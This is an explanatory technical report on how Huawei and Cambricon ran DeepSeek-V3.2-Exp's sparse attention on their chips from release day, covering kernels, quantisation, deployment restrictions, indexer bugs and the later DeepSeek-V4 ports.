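# DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's Day-Zero Support on Huawei Ascend and Cambricon Chips

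## What DeepSeek released and what a chip needed to run it

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It is open-weight, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware, as long as someone has written the software for that hardware. On the same day, two Chinese chipmakers, Huawei and Cambricon, announced that the model ran on their AI chips and published code for running it. Engineers call working code for a chip on the day of a model's release "day-zero support".

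Day-zero support is ordinary on Nvidia's chips, because most developers write for Nvidia first, but it was more of a surprise on Chinese chips. V3.2-Exp has a new kind of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the words before it, and this requires new code on every chip. The event may be evidence that the software for Chinese AI chips had matured, that Chinese labs and chipmakers had started to prepare releases together, or both. How strongly it supports either interpretation depends a good deal on how much new code the model needed and how much of that code DeepSeek provided.

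### The release

DeepSeek published the weights, a technical report and the source code of the main new kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one computation on a chip. The weights came under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. In its release note DeepSeek also announced a cut of more than 50% in the prices of its API, the paid service through which other people's programs call the model. Output became cheaper still: by the figures in The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, a million tokens of generated text went from $1.68 to $0.42. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

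DeepSeek called V3.2-Exp "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture" on its model card. The company had added DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) to its existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it further. With DSA, each token attends only to a selected set of earlier tokens. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), this was the only change to the architecture, and the company kept the later training stages the same so that any difference in scores would come from the attention.

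In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2-Exp scored about the same as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. Both got 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. V3.2-Exp did better on Codeforces programming contests (a rating of 2121 against 2046) and worse on the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition (83.6 against 86.1). DeepSeek attributed the lower mathematics score to V3.2-Exp generating fewer tokens before it answered, and the gap closed when the company tested intermediate versions that generated about as many as V3.1-Terminus. V3.2-Exp later scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, an outside test of long documents, according to DeepSeek's paper on the follow-up model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

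V3.2-Exp differs from V3.1-Terminus only in its attention, so a chip that already ran V3.1-Terminus had working kernels for nearly everything in the new model. The remaining work for its engineers was to support the new attention, which was hard.

### From the model to the chip

The download is mostly a list of numbers. DeepSeek (2026) counted 671 billion of them for V3.2, which has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp. A chip needs several layers of software to produce an answer from these numbers.

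The top layer is the inference framework, such as vLLM or SGLang, both widely used and open source. The framework loads the weights, spreads them over several chips, groups requests from many users into batches and calls the kernels in the right order. For V3.2-Exp, vLLM's first-day instructions called for eight of Nvidia's H200 chips or sixteen H100s. The middle layer is the kernels, which do specific computations such as multiplying matrices or computing attention. The bottom layer is the chipmaker's own platform, with the compiler and libraries that turn a kernel's source code into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, AMD's kernel language is HIP, and Huawei's platform is CANN.

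The framework is fairly easy to port between chips, since much of it is ordinary code for moving data around. Kernels are harder to port because a fast kernel depends on how much memory the chip has next to its arithmetic units, which number formats it can multiply, and which special instructions it offers. So a CUDA kernel won't run on a Huawei chip, and even a faithful translation may run slowly.

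What a chip needs also depends on whether the task is training or inference. In training, a computer runs the model forwards on some text, measures the error, then works backwards through the same computations to work out how to adjust each weight. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer does only the forward run. Inference has two phases, prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt, and decoding, when it produces the answer one token at a time. Day-zero support concerns only inference, and training needs its own kernels. In November 2025 an outside developer, lemyx (2025), published a kernel in *tilelang-dsa* for just one part of DSA's training. On Nvidia hardware its forward run took about 2.2 times as long as FlashAttention, a standard fast attention kernel, and its backward run about 5.1 times as long. The kernel was a prototype and left out two of the features that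 make DSA efficient, but it gives an idea of how much work remains once a model runs at all.

In the simplest case, a framework that reaches DSA on a chip for which nobody has written the kernels stops with an error. An engineer can try to build the new step from general operations that every AI chip has, such as matrix multiplication and sorting, but this takes a lot of memory. DSA scores each pair of a token and an earlier token. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the full table of scores has about 17 billion cells, or 69 gigabytes per layer of the model at four bytes a cell. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Frameworks can cut the prompt into chunks to keep the table smaller, but the chip still has to write scores to slow memory and read them back. The vLLM team had a version of this problem on Nvidia's own chips, where its first release wrote out the whole table for a batch before picking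 the best scores.

On the first day, vLLM supported the model on only two generations of Nvidia chips, the recent Hopper and Blackwell. The vLLM team was still planning support for older Nvidia chips, AMD's chips and Google's TPUs, while the versions of vLLM for Huawei's and Cambricon's chips already supported the model.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention step by step

In ordinary attention, the model turns each token into a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token and uses the results to weight an average of the values. The work grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt twice as long takes four times as much computation. DeepSeek's models already used a variant called Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which compresses each token's key and value into one small entry and caches it. However,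 the model still has to read the entries for all earlier tokens when it processes each token.

DSA puts a cheap selection stage in front of MLA. The selector, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, has small queries and keys of its own, separate from those of the main attention. For the current token t and an earlier token s it computes

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU( q(t,j) · k(s) )

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which are parallel scorers. For head j, q(t,j) is the query of the current token, k(s) is the key of the earlier token, and the dot between them means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. ReLU turns negative results into zero. The weight w(t,j), which also comes from the current token, sets how much head j counts. For example, if two heads have weights 0.6 and 0.4 and dot products 3 and −2, ReLU leaves 3 and 0, so the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4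 × 0 = 1.8. All heads share a single key per earlier token (*AttentionIndex*, 2026), which keeps the stored data small.

After scoring, the chip picks the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores and produces a list of their positions. If the text so far has fewer than 2,048 tokens, vLLM fills the empty places in the list with −1. The main attention then fetches only the MLA entries at the listed positions.

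This requires two new kernels, and *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) divides the work the same way. The indexer kernel computes scores and returns positions, and the sparse attention kernel uses those positions to compute attention. The sparse kernel is hard to run efficiently because chips read memory fastest in long unbroken runs, and the 2,048 chosen entries may lie anywhere in the cache.

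An indexer this crude can choose well because DeepSeek trained its scores to resemble the pattern of the model's full attention. For 1,000 steps, DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens.

At the end of a 131,072-token context, the longest the model accepts, ordinary attention reads 131,072 entries for the next token and DSA reads 2,048, which is 64 times fewer. Over the prefill of a whole prompt of that length, the average reduction is closer to 32 times, because early tokens have few predecessors to skip. Below 2,048 tokens, DSA selects every entry, so it reads as many as ordinary attention. DeepSeek wrote a separate mode to process short prompts faster.

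These figures cover the main attention only. The indexer still has to process every earlier token to choose which ones to keep, so its work grows with the square of the length during prefill, and in proportion to the length for each token during decoding, as *ADIndex* (2026) sets out. DeepSeek limited this work by giving the indexer few heads, small vectors and FP8, an eight-bit number format. But the indexer runs in every layer, and at long contexts it accounts for a significant part of attention's computation, according to *IndexCache* (2026). The rest of the model needs as much computation as before, so the saving in money is well short of 64 times. By The Decoder's reading of DeepSeek's measurements at 128K tokens, prefill became about 3.5 times cheaper and decoding six to seven times cheaper. DeepSeek took those measurements on Nvidia H800 chips with its own optimised kernels. They are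 a poor guide to the saving on another chip, where a slow indexer kernel could cancel much of it.

DSA also changes how a framework stores data. The indexer's keys need their own cache beside the MLA cache, and the two have different layouts. In vLLM's eight-bit format, the MLA cache holds 656 bytes per token: 512 bytes of compressed content, 16 bytes of scale factors for converting the eight-bit numbers back, and 128 bytes of position information at higher precision. The indexer cache groups tokens into blocks of 64, with all the keys at the front and their scale factors at the end, so each token's data is split. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes the same mismatch in SGLang. Its developers had to support two page sizes (the unit in which a framework allocates cache memory) inside one attention module, 64 tokens for the indexer and one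 token for the sparse attention. When requests are batched, the indexer kernel also needs the start and end of each user's text so that one request doesn't select tokens from another.

Details like these are easy to get slightly wrong, and the model may still run. On 17 November 2025, DeepSeek reported such a mistake in its own demonstration code. Both the indexer and MLA mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, but MLA expects the members of each pair side by side and the indexer does not. The demonstration code had used the wrong arrangement in the indexer. This may have made the model's output worse for seven weeks, and anyone who had copied that part of the code would have copied the error.

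### TileLang and DeepSeek's two sets of kernels

DeepSeek published its new kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, an open-source language that developers at Peking University and elsewhere had introduced that spring. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *TileLang* that most AI kernels follow a simple pattern. Each kernel copies a block of data (a tile) from the chip's large, slow memory into its small, fast memory, computes with it, and moves on to the next. In the language, the programmer writes down this flow of tiles, and the compiler handles most of the rest, including which thread does what and how the data is arranged in fast memory.

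Their opening example multiplies two matrices, A and B, of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. In outline:

```
for each 128 × 128 tile of the result:
    total = 0
    repeat 32 times:
        copy the next 128 × 32 tile of A into fast memory
        copy the next 32 × 128 tile of B into fast memory
        total = total + (tile of A × tile of B)
    copy total into the result
```

The result has 64 tiles, and the chip can work on many of them at once. Another instruction makes the chip copy in the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones. In CUDA the programmer would manage all of this by hand. Wang and colleagues wrote an MLA kernel in about 70 lines of TileLang, and on an H100 it reached up to 98% of the speed of FlashMLA, DeepSeek's hand-optimised version.

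Despite that result, DeepSeek still used CUDA. On the model card, it recommended the TileLang kernels for their "better readability and research-purpose design", and pointed users who wanted "high-performance CUDA kernels" to DeepGEMM for the indexer and FlashMLA for the sparse attention. It made the same distinction in the release note, recommending TileLang for "rapid research prototyping". When vLLM added support for the model on Nvidia chips, it used the CUDA kernels from DeepGEMM and FlashMLA.

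### Did TileLang make the model portable?

Accounts of the release often give TileLang a larger role. The Decoder described it as a framework that runs on multiple hardware platforms, and concluded that V3.2-Exp could run on Huawei and Cambricon chips "out of the box". It seems natural that a compiler could translate the kernels for any chip if they are written in a language that isn't tied to Nvidia.

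But someone has to write that compiler for each chip. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tested TileLang only on Nvidia and AMD chips, and left NPUs, the class of AI chip that includes Huawei's Ascend, to future work. Supporting a new chip takes a lot of work, as the matrix multiplication in the sketch above shows. It is a single line of TileLang, but that line calls Nvidia's library on Nvidia chips, and AMD's library and hand-written HIP code on AMD chips. A new chip needs an equivalent for every such operation. The example code on TileLang's package page names only two targets, CUDA and HIP. DeepSeek's release note refers to "Key GPU kernels" and doesn't mention Huawei or Cambricon.

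The portability argument does hold for AMD, because TileLang kernels ran the new attention on a second company's hardware on the day of release. LMSYS's first-day post includes two commands for running V3.2-Exp on AMD's MI350X and MI355X chips. One uses TileLang for prefill and AMD's own kernel library for decoding, and the other uses TileLang for both. The kernels ran with several optimisations switched off, including the eight-bit cache and the combined kernel for picking the top scores, and LMSYS gave no speeds. The post still listed TileLang support as future work, so this was probably an early version.

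Code that runs on a chip also doesn't necessarily run fast. In *Quickly Developing Powerful Flash Attention Using TileLang on AMD Instinct MI300X GPU*, Huang and Wang (2026) later had software try 108 combinations of tile size, thread count and other settings for an ordinary TileLang attention kernel on one AMD chip. The fastest took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 0.55 for a version in Triton, a rival language. The same source code can be used on different chips, but the settings that make it fast have to be found again for each one.

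For Huawei's chips, LMSYS's command selects a separate attention module named "ascend", and Huawei and Cambricon each wrote their own kernels. DeepSeek's TileLang code could still have helped them as a reference. The indexer's one-line formula leaves out the scale factors, the masking and the handling of short texts, which an engineer can find more easily in a short, clear kernel than in an optimised one. The engineer can also run that kernel on an Nvidia chip and check the new kernel's output against it. The vLLM team, which worked on Nvidia hardware and already had fast CUDA kernels, still called DeepSeek's TileLang kernel for the top-k selection "a great reference" for its own next version. DeepSeek's own library of TileLang kernels did not run on Huawei's chips until 2026, when it did so through a second back end written for them, according to CodeKK's copy of the library's documentation.

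## How Huawei and Cambricon ran the model on the first day

Huawei and Cambricon each had to write the two new kernels and connect them to an inference framework. They also had to fit a very large model into their chips' memory, and this requirement mostly determined how many chips a user needed.

### Fitting the model into memory

V3.2-Exp's 671 billion parameters take about 671 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each and about 1,342 GB at 16 bits. Huawei's Atlas 800 A3 server has eight Ascend cards, each with two processors, and each processor has 64 GB of memory, for a total of 1,024 GB. The model fits at 8 bits, with about 350 GB left over, but not at 16.

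In practice, a little less memory is left over. SGLang's documentation for *DeepSeek-V3.2* on Ascend lists the 8-bit download as 694 GB, a size partly due to an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. Each of the 16 processors then holds about 43 GB of weights and has about 20 GB left for the caches and working space. Huawei's older A2 server has only eight 64 GB processors, so a user needs two servers.

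The same calculation explains why vLLM needed sixteen H100s but only eight H200s. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, slightly too little for the weights, while eight H200s have 1,128 GB.

DeepSeek distributes its weights in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format that recent Nvidia chips can multiply directly. Huawei's Ascend chips used other formats. A Chinese blog post titled *DeepSeek-V3.2实验版发布,国产芯片Day0适配,API大幅降价!* reproduces DeepSeek's instructions for its earlier model V3, which list INT8 (whole numbers from −128 to 127) and BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format) for Ascend.

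The INT8 method is W8A8 quantisation, which converts both the weights (W) and the activations (A), the model's intermediate results, to 8-bit integers. The software divides the largest absolute value in a group of numbers by 127 to get a scale factor, then divides every number in the group by that factor and rounds. The chip multiplies and adds the integers, which is fast, and applies the scale factors to the total. The weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.03, for example, have a scale factor of about 0.0039 and become 127, −51 and 8. Converted back, they are 0.500, −0.201 and 0.031, so little precision is lost. But one large number can make the rest of its group much less precise. If the same group also contained 10, the scale factor would be about 0.079, and 0.03 would round to zero. FP8 handles such outliers better because its values are closer together near zero.

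Because the formats differed, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) was a bit optimistic for Huawei in concluding that the same model files could run on Nvidia and Chinese chips with only minimal changes. The first-day SGLang command from LMSYS pointed to DeepSeek's original download and asked for INT8, but the later Ascend instructions for both SGLang and vLLM have the user download an already converted copy.

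BF16 avoids the rounding but uses twice as much memory. Ascend-SACT's guide to running *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* in BF16 requires at least 32 Huawei 910B chips and limits each request to 16,384 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer.

### Huawei's kernels

Huawei published its inference code and its kernels. It wrote the main kernels in Ascend C, its low-level kernel language, and put the source in a public repository called cann-recipes-infer. In its summary of the announcement, Particle News mentioned two new kernels, LI (the lightning indexer) and SFA (sparse flash attention).

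The Ascend-SACT guide covers a slightly later version of vLLM-Ascend, but it gives an idea of what installing the kernels involved. The user compiles them for a particular chip, installs them beside CANN, and runs five tests. One test covers the indexer, and two cover the sparse attention, including a variant that reads entries stored in a compact number format and converts them back. The other two cover the steps just before attention and part of the feed-forward layers. The versions of all the main components must match, and on servers with Intel-type processors the user also has to turn off the installer's version check. An engineer could follow these steps in an afternoon, but most users of Nvidia hardware never compile a kernel.

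Huawei also wrote the sparse attention in TileLang, which required a separate Ascend version of the compiler. CANN's user guide, *NPU TileLang 使用指南*, includes the test for this kernel. The test creates 128 query tokens and 32,768 cache entries filled with random numbers, and randomly selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. It then runs the kernel and compares the output with a slow, direct calculation of the same attention, allowing differences of about 1%. This is a reasonably good check of the kernel's arithmetic, but it doesn't measure speed or show whether the indexer chooses the right positions, since the positions in the test are random.

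A third version used PyPTO, Huawei's own framework for writing kernels as operations on tiles. According to uv-xiao's *A First Look at PyPTO*, the framework's designers didn't expect a compiler to find the best settings by itself in reasonable time. The programmer therefore sets the tile sizes and some compiler options by hand, and the framework divides up the work, schedules it and moves data in and out of fast memory. The example uv-xiao examined prepares the indexer's queries by multiplying them out, applying a Hadamard transform and converting the result to 8-bit integers.

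The Hadamard transform deals with the outlier problem by mixing the numbers in a list so that a single large one spreads over all of them. For instance, the pair (10, 0) becomes roughly (7.1, 7.1). Applying the transform to both queries and keys preserves their dot products, so the scores don't change, but the numbers are easier to store in 8 bits. The vLLM team left this step out on Nvidia chips because it saw no effect on accuracy. The step probably matters more with integers. Huawei's sample collection, *pypto-gym*, now has PyPTO versions of V3.2-Exp's MLA, sparse attention and indexer.

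Ascend C gives the most control over the chip, so the kernels written in it were the ones for actual use, as the CUDA kernels were on Nvidia's side. The TileLang and PyPTO versions of the same kernels look more like demonstrations that developers could write for Ascend without learning Ascend C. In a test log from two weeks after the release, vLLM-Ascend loads the compiled custom kernels and reports that Triton isn't available.

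### Huawei's two routes and what they left out

Users could run the model on Ascend through SGLang or vLLM. SGLang was easier because LMSYS offered ready-made software images for both A2 and A3 servers. DeepSeek's model card for *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists these images next to those for Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware reported that vLLM users had to follow instructions in the vLLM-Ascend repository to install the custom kernels.

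LMSYS's Ascend command uses tensor parallelism to split the model across 16 processors. Each processor holds a slice of every large matrix, computes its part of the result, and exchanges that part with the others at every layer. The command processes prompts in chunks of up to 32,768 tokens, so a 131,072-token prompt takes four passes.

Prefix caching (SGLang calls its version the radix cache) was off. This feature keeps the cache entries from earlier requests and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. If someone asks ten questions about a 100,000-token document, the chips process the document once with prefix caching and ten times without it, for a total of about a million tokens. DSA makes prefix caching harder to support because the framework has to save and find the indexer's keys as well as the MLA entries. LMSYS's Nvidia and AMD commands leave the feature on. For a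 company that serves long conversations, running without it could easily add more computation than DSA saves.

### Huawei's speed claim

Engineers usually describe a language model's speed with two measures. Time to first token is the wait before the answer starts, and depends mainly on prefill. Time per output token is the interval between later tokens, and depends on decoding. *DeepSeek-V3.2实验版发布,国产芯片Day0适配,API大幅降价!* reports that Huawei claimed a first token in under 2 seconds and later tokens in under 30 milliseconds each, for a 128K-token input on Ascend hardware. At those limits, a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 seconds.

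These are good numbers for a user, but they are hard to interpret without the number of chips and the load, which the post doesn't give. Processing 131,072 tokens in 2 seconds requires a speed of at least 65,000 tokens a second. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the prompt requires around 9.7 quadrillion operations, not counting attention. Finishing these in 2 seconds requires several times the peak speed of one Ascend chip. Huawei must have used many chips on a single prompt, and a company can reduce the wait by adding more. The number of simultaneous users matters just as much for the 30-millisecond figure. Larger batches produce more tokens in total but slow down each user's answer, so a test with one user may be a poor guide to the cost of running a busy service.

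It is tempting to attach the figures to CloudMatrix 384, the system of 384 linked Ascend chips from which Huawei Cloud served the model. The post describes that service separately, though, and gives no speed for it. (Huawei Cloud advertised a context of 160K tokens. DeepSeek's measurements end at 128K, but vLLM's recipe for *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* also lists a maximum of 163,840.)

Later figures suggest that the claim was plausible but hard to achieve. MichelleWu351 (2026), in *[NPU] Update DeepSeek-V3.2 model deployment instructions in documentation* revised SGLang's recommended set-up for A3 servers in March 2026. The old entry listed 30 milliseconds per output token with a 64K input and a 3K answer, and the new one listed 20 milliseconds with a 128K input and a 1K answer. For months, then, SGLang's public set-up matched Huawei's first-day interval only at half the input length. Huawei may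 have used its own faster code, more chips or a lighter load. By March, outsiders had a script for doing better than 30 milliseconds at the full length.

### Cambricon's port

Cambricon published the source code of vLLM-MLU, its version of vLLM, with a short guide to running *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*. Its engineers had first written the new kernels in Triton, a higher-level language that let them get the new attention working quickly. They then wrote fused kernels in BangC, the company's low-level language, for speed. A fused kernel combines several steps, so intermediate results can stay in the chip's fast memory instead of going to slow memory and back between steps.

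Running the model required four servers with eight MLU chips each. The command splits the model 32 ways with tensor parallelism, so the chips have to exchange partial results over the network between servers as well as inside each one. Most of V3.2-Exp's layers have 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them. The command also turns on expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different chips (here 8 per chip) instead of splitting every expert across all 32.

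It is unclear why Cambricon used 32 chips, because it didn't name the chip model, its memory or the number format. Each chip would hold about 21 GB of weights at 8 bits, or about 42 GB at 16 bits. Users following the guide download DeepSeek's FP8 weights and set no quantisation option, so the software may have converted the weights to 16 bits while loading, which would explain the number of servers. But Cambricon may also have wanted the extra memory for caches, or just used the machines it had.

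Several other settings restrict the port:

- **Eager mode.** The server's ordinary processor launches every kernel separately. In the alternative, graph mode, the framework records the whole sequence of kernels once and then replays it with a single command. The difference matters most in decoding, when each token needs a long series of small kernels and the chip may finish one before the next arrives. Cambricon's commands force eager mode. LMSYS's AMD commands also turn graphs off, so this was a common shortcut for a new port.
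- **A 40,000-token limit.** This covers the prompt and the answer together and is less than a third of 128K. DSA still helps at that length, since the main attention reads about 20 times fewer entries for the last token, but its largest savings come later. The limit is an option in a sample command, and Cambricon may have been able to run longer texts.
- **No prefix caching.** As on Ascend, the chips process repeated text from the start each time.
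- **vLLM 0.9.1.** The port builds on an older release. Two weeks later vLLM-Ascend was already working with version 0.11.0. An older base is more stable for the people doing the port, but users miss whatever the main project has added since.

Cambricon's port was only partly open. The code was open source, but the guide relies on a software image with Cambricon's own libraries, and the code couldn't have run without that image. The company told readers to contact it for the complete hardware and software environment.

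Cambricon said it had reached "industry-leading" computing efficiency with the new model, but its announcement gives no tokens per second, latency or comparison with another chip, so the claim can't be checked. The announcement demonstrates the model with two scripts. One completes three short phrases, such as "The capital of France is", with at most 10 tokens each. The other sends a single request for 50 tokens, and the model replies with sensible text about trends in AI. In the version reposted by the electronics site Elecfans, the first script ends in a typo that would stop it from running. The demonstration is good evidence that the model loaded and worked on Cambricon's chips, but weak evidence of anything more.

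A third Chinese chipmaker, Hygon, also announced same-day support, which it called "zero-wait" deployment, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Nvidia on the same day

The Nvidia version was also unfinished on the first day, so it would be unfair to compare these ports with a finished product. vLLM's expert parallelism had a bug, and the team told users to rely on tensor parallelism instead. The team was still checking accuracy against DeepSeek's official results. It had matched the expected scores on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, but with an earlier version of the weights. It also hadn't yet added DeepSeek's special mode for short prompts. SGLang lacked multi-token prediction, which speeds up decoding by guessing several tokens ahead, and hadn't yet added its eight-bit cache.

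| First-day instructions | Chips | Number format | Prefix caching | Graph mode | Length limit in the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on Nvidia | 8 H200s or 16 H100s | FP8 | left on | left on | none |
| SGLang on Ascend | 16 processors (one A3 server) | INT8 | off | left on | none |
| vLLM-MLU on Cambricon | 32 | not given | off | off | 40,000 tokens |

Support was still better on Nvidia chips. Users could start the model on one server with a single command, and Red Hat (2025) presented support on the H100, H200 and H20 as working "out-of-the-box". Huawei's SGLang port was fairly close. It ran on one server from a ready-made image but lacked one major feature. Cambricon's port was further behind, at least judging by its published instructions. None of the three teams published a throughput figure for the new model that would allow a cost comparison.

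### Errors that short tests could not catch

The first tests on Chinese chips could miss errors in DSA's indexer. DSA selects every token of a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, so a faulty indexer would not change the answer. Cambricon's sample prompts were a few words long, so they didn't test the selection.

The same goes for an early test of vLLM-Ascend. On 14 October 2025, MengqingCao (2025) adapted the port to vLLM 0.11.0 and removed some of its patches to vLLM's own code, with others still to be removed. To check the result, MengqingCao ran seven short prompts on 16 processors in eager mode, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, half the length at which the indexer starts to matter. The vLLM team had sensibly advised users to try long inputs or long answers.

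An indexer error did get through in vLLM-Ascend. Its original PyTorch code had the same kind of position mistake as DeepSeek's demonstration code, perhaps because its developers had worked from that code. For a key with four numbers, a, b, c and d, MLA rotates neighbours together (a with b, c with d), while the indexer should pair a with c and b with d. If the software gets this wrong for the keys but not for the queries, their dot product no longer properly reflects the distance between two tokens. The indexer then picks some of the wrong tokens in a long text. The model still writes fluently but may miss relevant information.

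The vLLM-Ascend developers corrected the mistake, then accidentally reintroduced it in a later change that passed the project's automatic tests. rjg-lyh (2026), in *[bugfix][accuracy] Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope*, restored the correction, which the project accepted on 18 March 2026, almost six months after the first-day announcement. The fix replaced one operation on the indexer's keys, in one file of vLLM-Ascend, and doesn't imply that SGLang or Huawei's own inference code had the error. rjg-lyh did not report how much accuracy users had lost.

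The restrictions also eased only partly. The 2026 vLLM-Ascend instructions for *DeepSeek-V3.2* use graph mode for decoding and multi-token prediction, and run the 8-bit model on one A3 server. They still turn off prefix caching, and the single-server command has a limit of 8,192 tokens. A four-server setup, with two servers for prefill and two for decoding, has a limit of 68,000 tokens but can generate answers for at most 32 requests at a time.

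## How the software developed after September 2025

People can call almost any chip software "mature" if nobody says what would count. Six tests make the question more concrete:

1. Engineers can get a new model running within days of its release.
2. The model gives correct answers, including on long texts.
3. The kernels run nearly as fast as the chip's arithmetic units and memory allow.
4. People outside the chipmaker can write fast kernels.
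5. Companies serve large numbers of real users from the chips.
6. Developers can also train large models on the chips.

The V3.2-Exp ports passed the first test in September 2025. The position error in vLLM-Ascend's indexer is evidence against Huawei on the second, and there was little public evidence on the other four. Most later evidence concerns Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's next generation of models, V4.

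### The DeepSeek-V4 ports

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Flash has 285 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, more than twice as many as V3.2-Exp. Like V3.2-Exp, V4 introduced a new attention mechanism. Some layers merge the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, and others merge those of every 128. In the 4-token layers, a lightning indexer then selects which merged entries to read, much as in V3.2-Exp's DSA. Chipmakers could therefore reuse some of their work on V3.2-Exp, but they needed new kernels for the merging and other new parts of the model.

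Huawei published an optimisation guide and benchmark figures on the day of release. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested V4 on many systems from the first day, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) concluded that only CUDA and Huawei's CANN properly supported it on that day. Only CUDA had worked on the first day when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. On AMD's MI355X, V4-Pro initially generated one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than people read. AMD's engineers made it over 100 times faster in 26 days.

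Shan and colleagues called V4 the "first major open model with first class Day 0 support" on Ascend. They presumably didn't count the V3.2-Exp port as first class, which seems fair given its restrictions. They also wrote that part of DeepSeek's own API had run on Huawei's chips since V4's release, which is some evidence on the production test, but they didn't say how large a part.

The evidence on speed is harder to use. Shan and colleagues studied a recording of V4-Flash generating tokens on 16 Ascend 950DT processors, a newer chip that Huawei designed for decoding and training. The chip did several things at once, such as running the expert that every token uses alongside the experts chosen for particular tokens. A small CPU inside the chip planned how to divide the sparse attention among the cores, so the chip didn't have to wait for the server's main processor. This is careful tuning,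 but we can't tell from the recording how close the whole system came to the chip's limit.

Huawei's benchmark reports the time per decoding step. With multi-token prediction, one step can produce several tokens if the model's guesses pass a check. At 20 milliseconds per step, a user gets 100 tokens a second if each step produces two tokens on average, and 75 if it produces 1.5. Huawei's method is sensible because this average depends on the text, but readers must supply their own figure before comparing the result with Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues promised a like-for-like comparison with the H200 and B200 in a later article.

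Users with older Ascend servers got lower speeds. SGLang's documentation describes a V4-Flash set-up on 16 A3 cards that takes 50 milliseconds per output token, or 20 tokens a second for each user, with an 8K prompt and a 1K answer. For GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, the documentation lists 32 milliseconds per token on 48 cards with a 128K prompt, 90% of which comes from the cache. Prefix caching, which was switched off in SGLang's first-day port of V3.2-Exp, evidently worked on Ascend by then.

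There is less evidence on correctness. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, from the outside software vendor Alauda, describes a load test on 16 older Ascend 910B3 chips. Alauda sent 480 requests at each of three load levels, with up to 32 running at the same time, and had no errors. This is good evidence that the service stayed up, but a load test doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so it could miss a fault like the one in vLLM-Ascend's indexer.

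Nvidia's software also had a serious correctness bug. One kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference framework, was written for a model that represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have stopped the program, so the framework produced invalid text for more than a week until SemiAnalysis found and fixed the problem. A single bug is therefore weak evidence that a platform is immature. The length of time a bug lasts is better evidence, and the one in vLLM-Ascend lasted for months.

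Cambricon also announced a same-day port of both V4 models and published the code in vLLM-MLU. According to Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*, Cambricon's engineers again wrote kernels in both Triton and BangC. They also used CNAgent, the company's AI agent for writing kernels and porting models. The new port could run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips and move data between chips during computation, two features the V3.2-Exp guide had not offered. Cambricon had now passed the first test twice, the second time with a much larger model. The announcement again gave no speed figures, so its performance claims were no easier to check than in 2025.

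### DeepSeek's own kernels for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, a year and a day after releasing V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek published an Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries for Huawei's chips. The Nvidia versions of two of these libraries, DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, had supplied the fast kernels for V3.2-Exp. The other three are DeepEP, which moves data between chips, TileKernels, which covers routine operations on lists of numbers, and DeepSelect, which picks items out of large sets of data. According to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, DeepSeek said that each component matched one it had already released for Nvidia.

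Huawei's engineers had to reproduce DeepSeek's finished V3.2-Exp design on a different chip, so at best they were ready on the day of release. A lab that writes its own Ascend kernels can test a new design on the chip before training the model, and change the design if it runs badly. It can also compare the new kernels with its own training code, layer by layer. If it serves users from Ascend, slow kernels raise its costs, so it has a strong reason to fix them.

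Labs with different model designs may benefit less, because DeepSeek will naturally tune its kernels for the matrix sizes and attention methods in its own models.

DeepSeek wanted one language for several chips. 龙 quotes the company's announcement at length in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. In it, DeepSeek argued that an independent software ecosystem first needs a general, simple, high-level language that can still reach the hardware's limit. The Ascend version of TileLang wraps Ascend C's low-level instructions. DeepSeek had already used TileLang for most of the kernels in V4's training, and it said every TileLang kernel it used in training now had a fast Ascend version.

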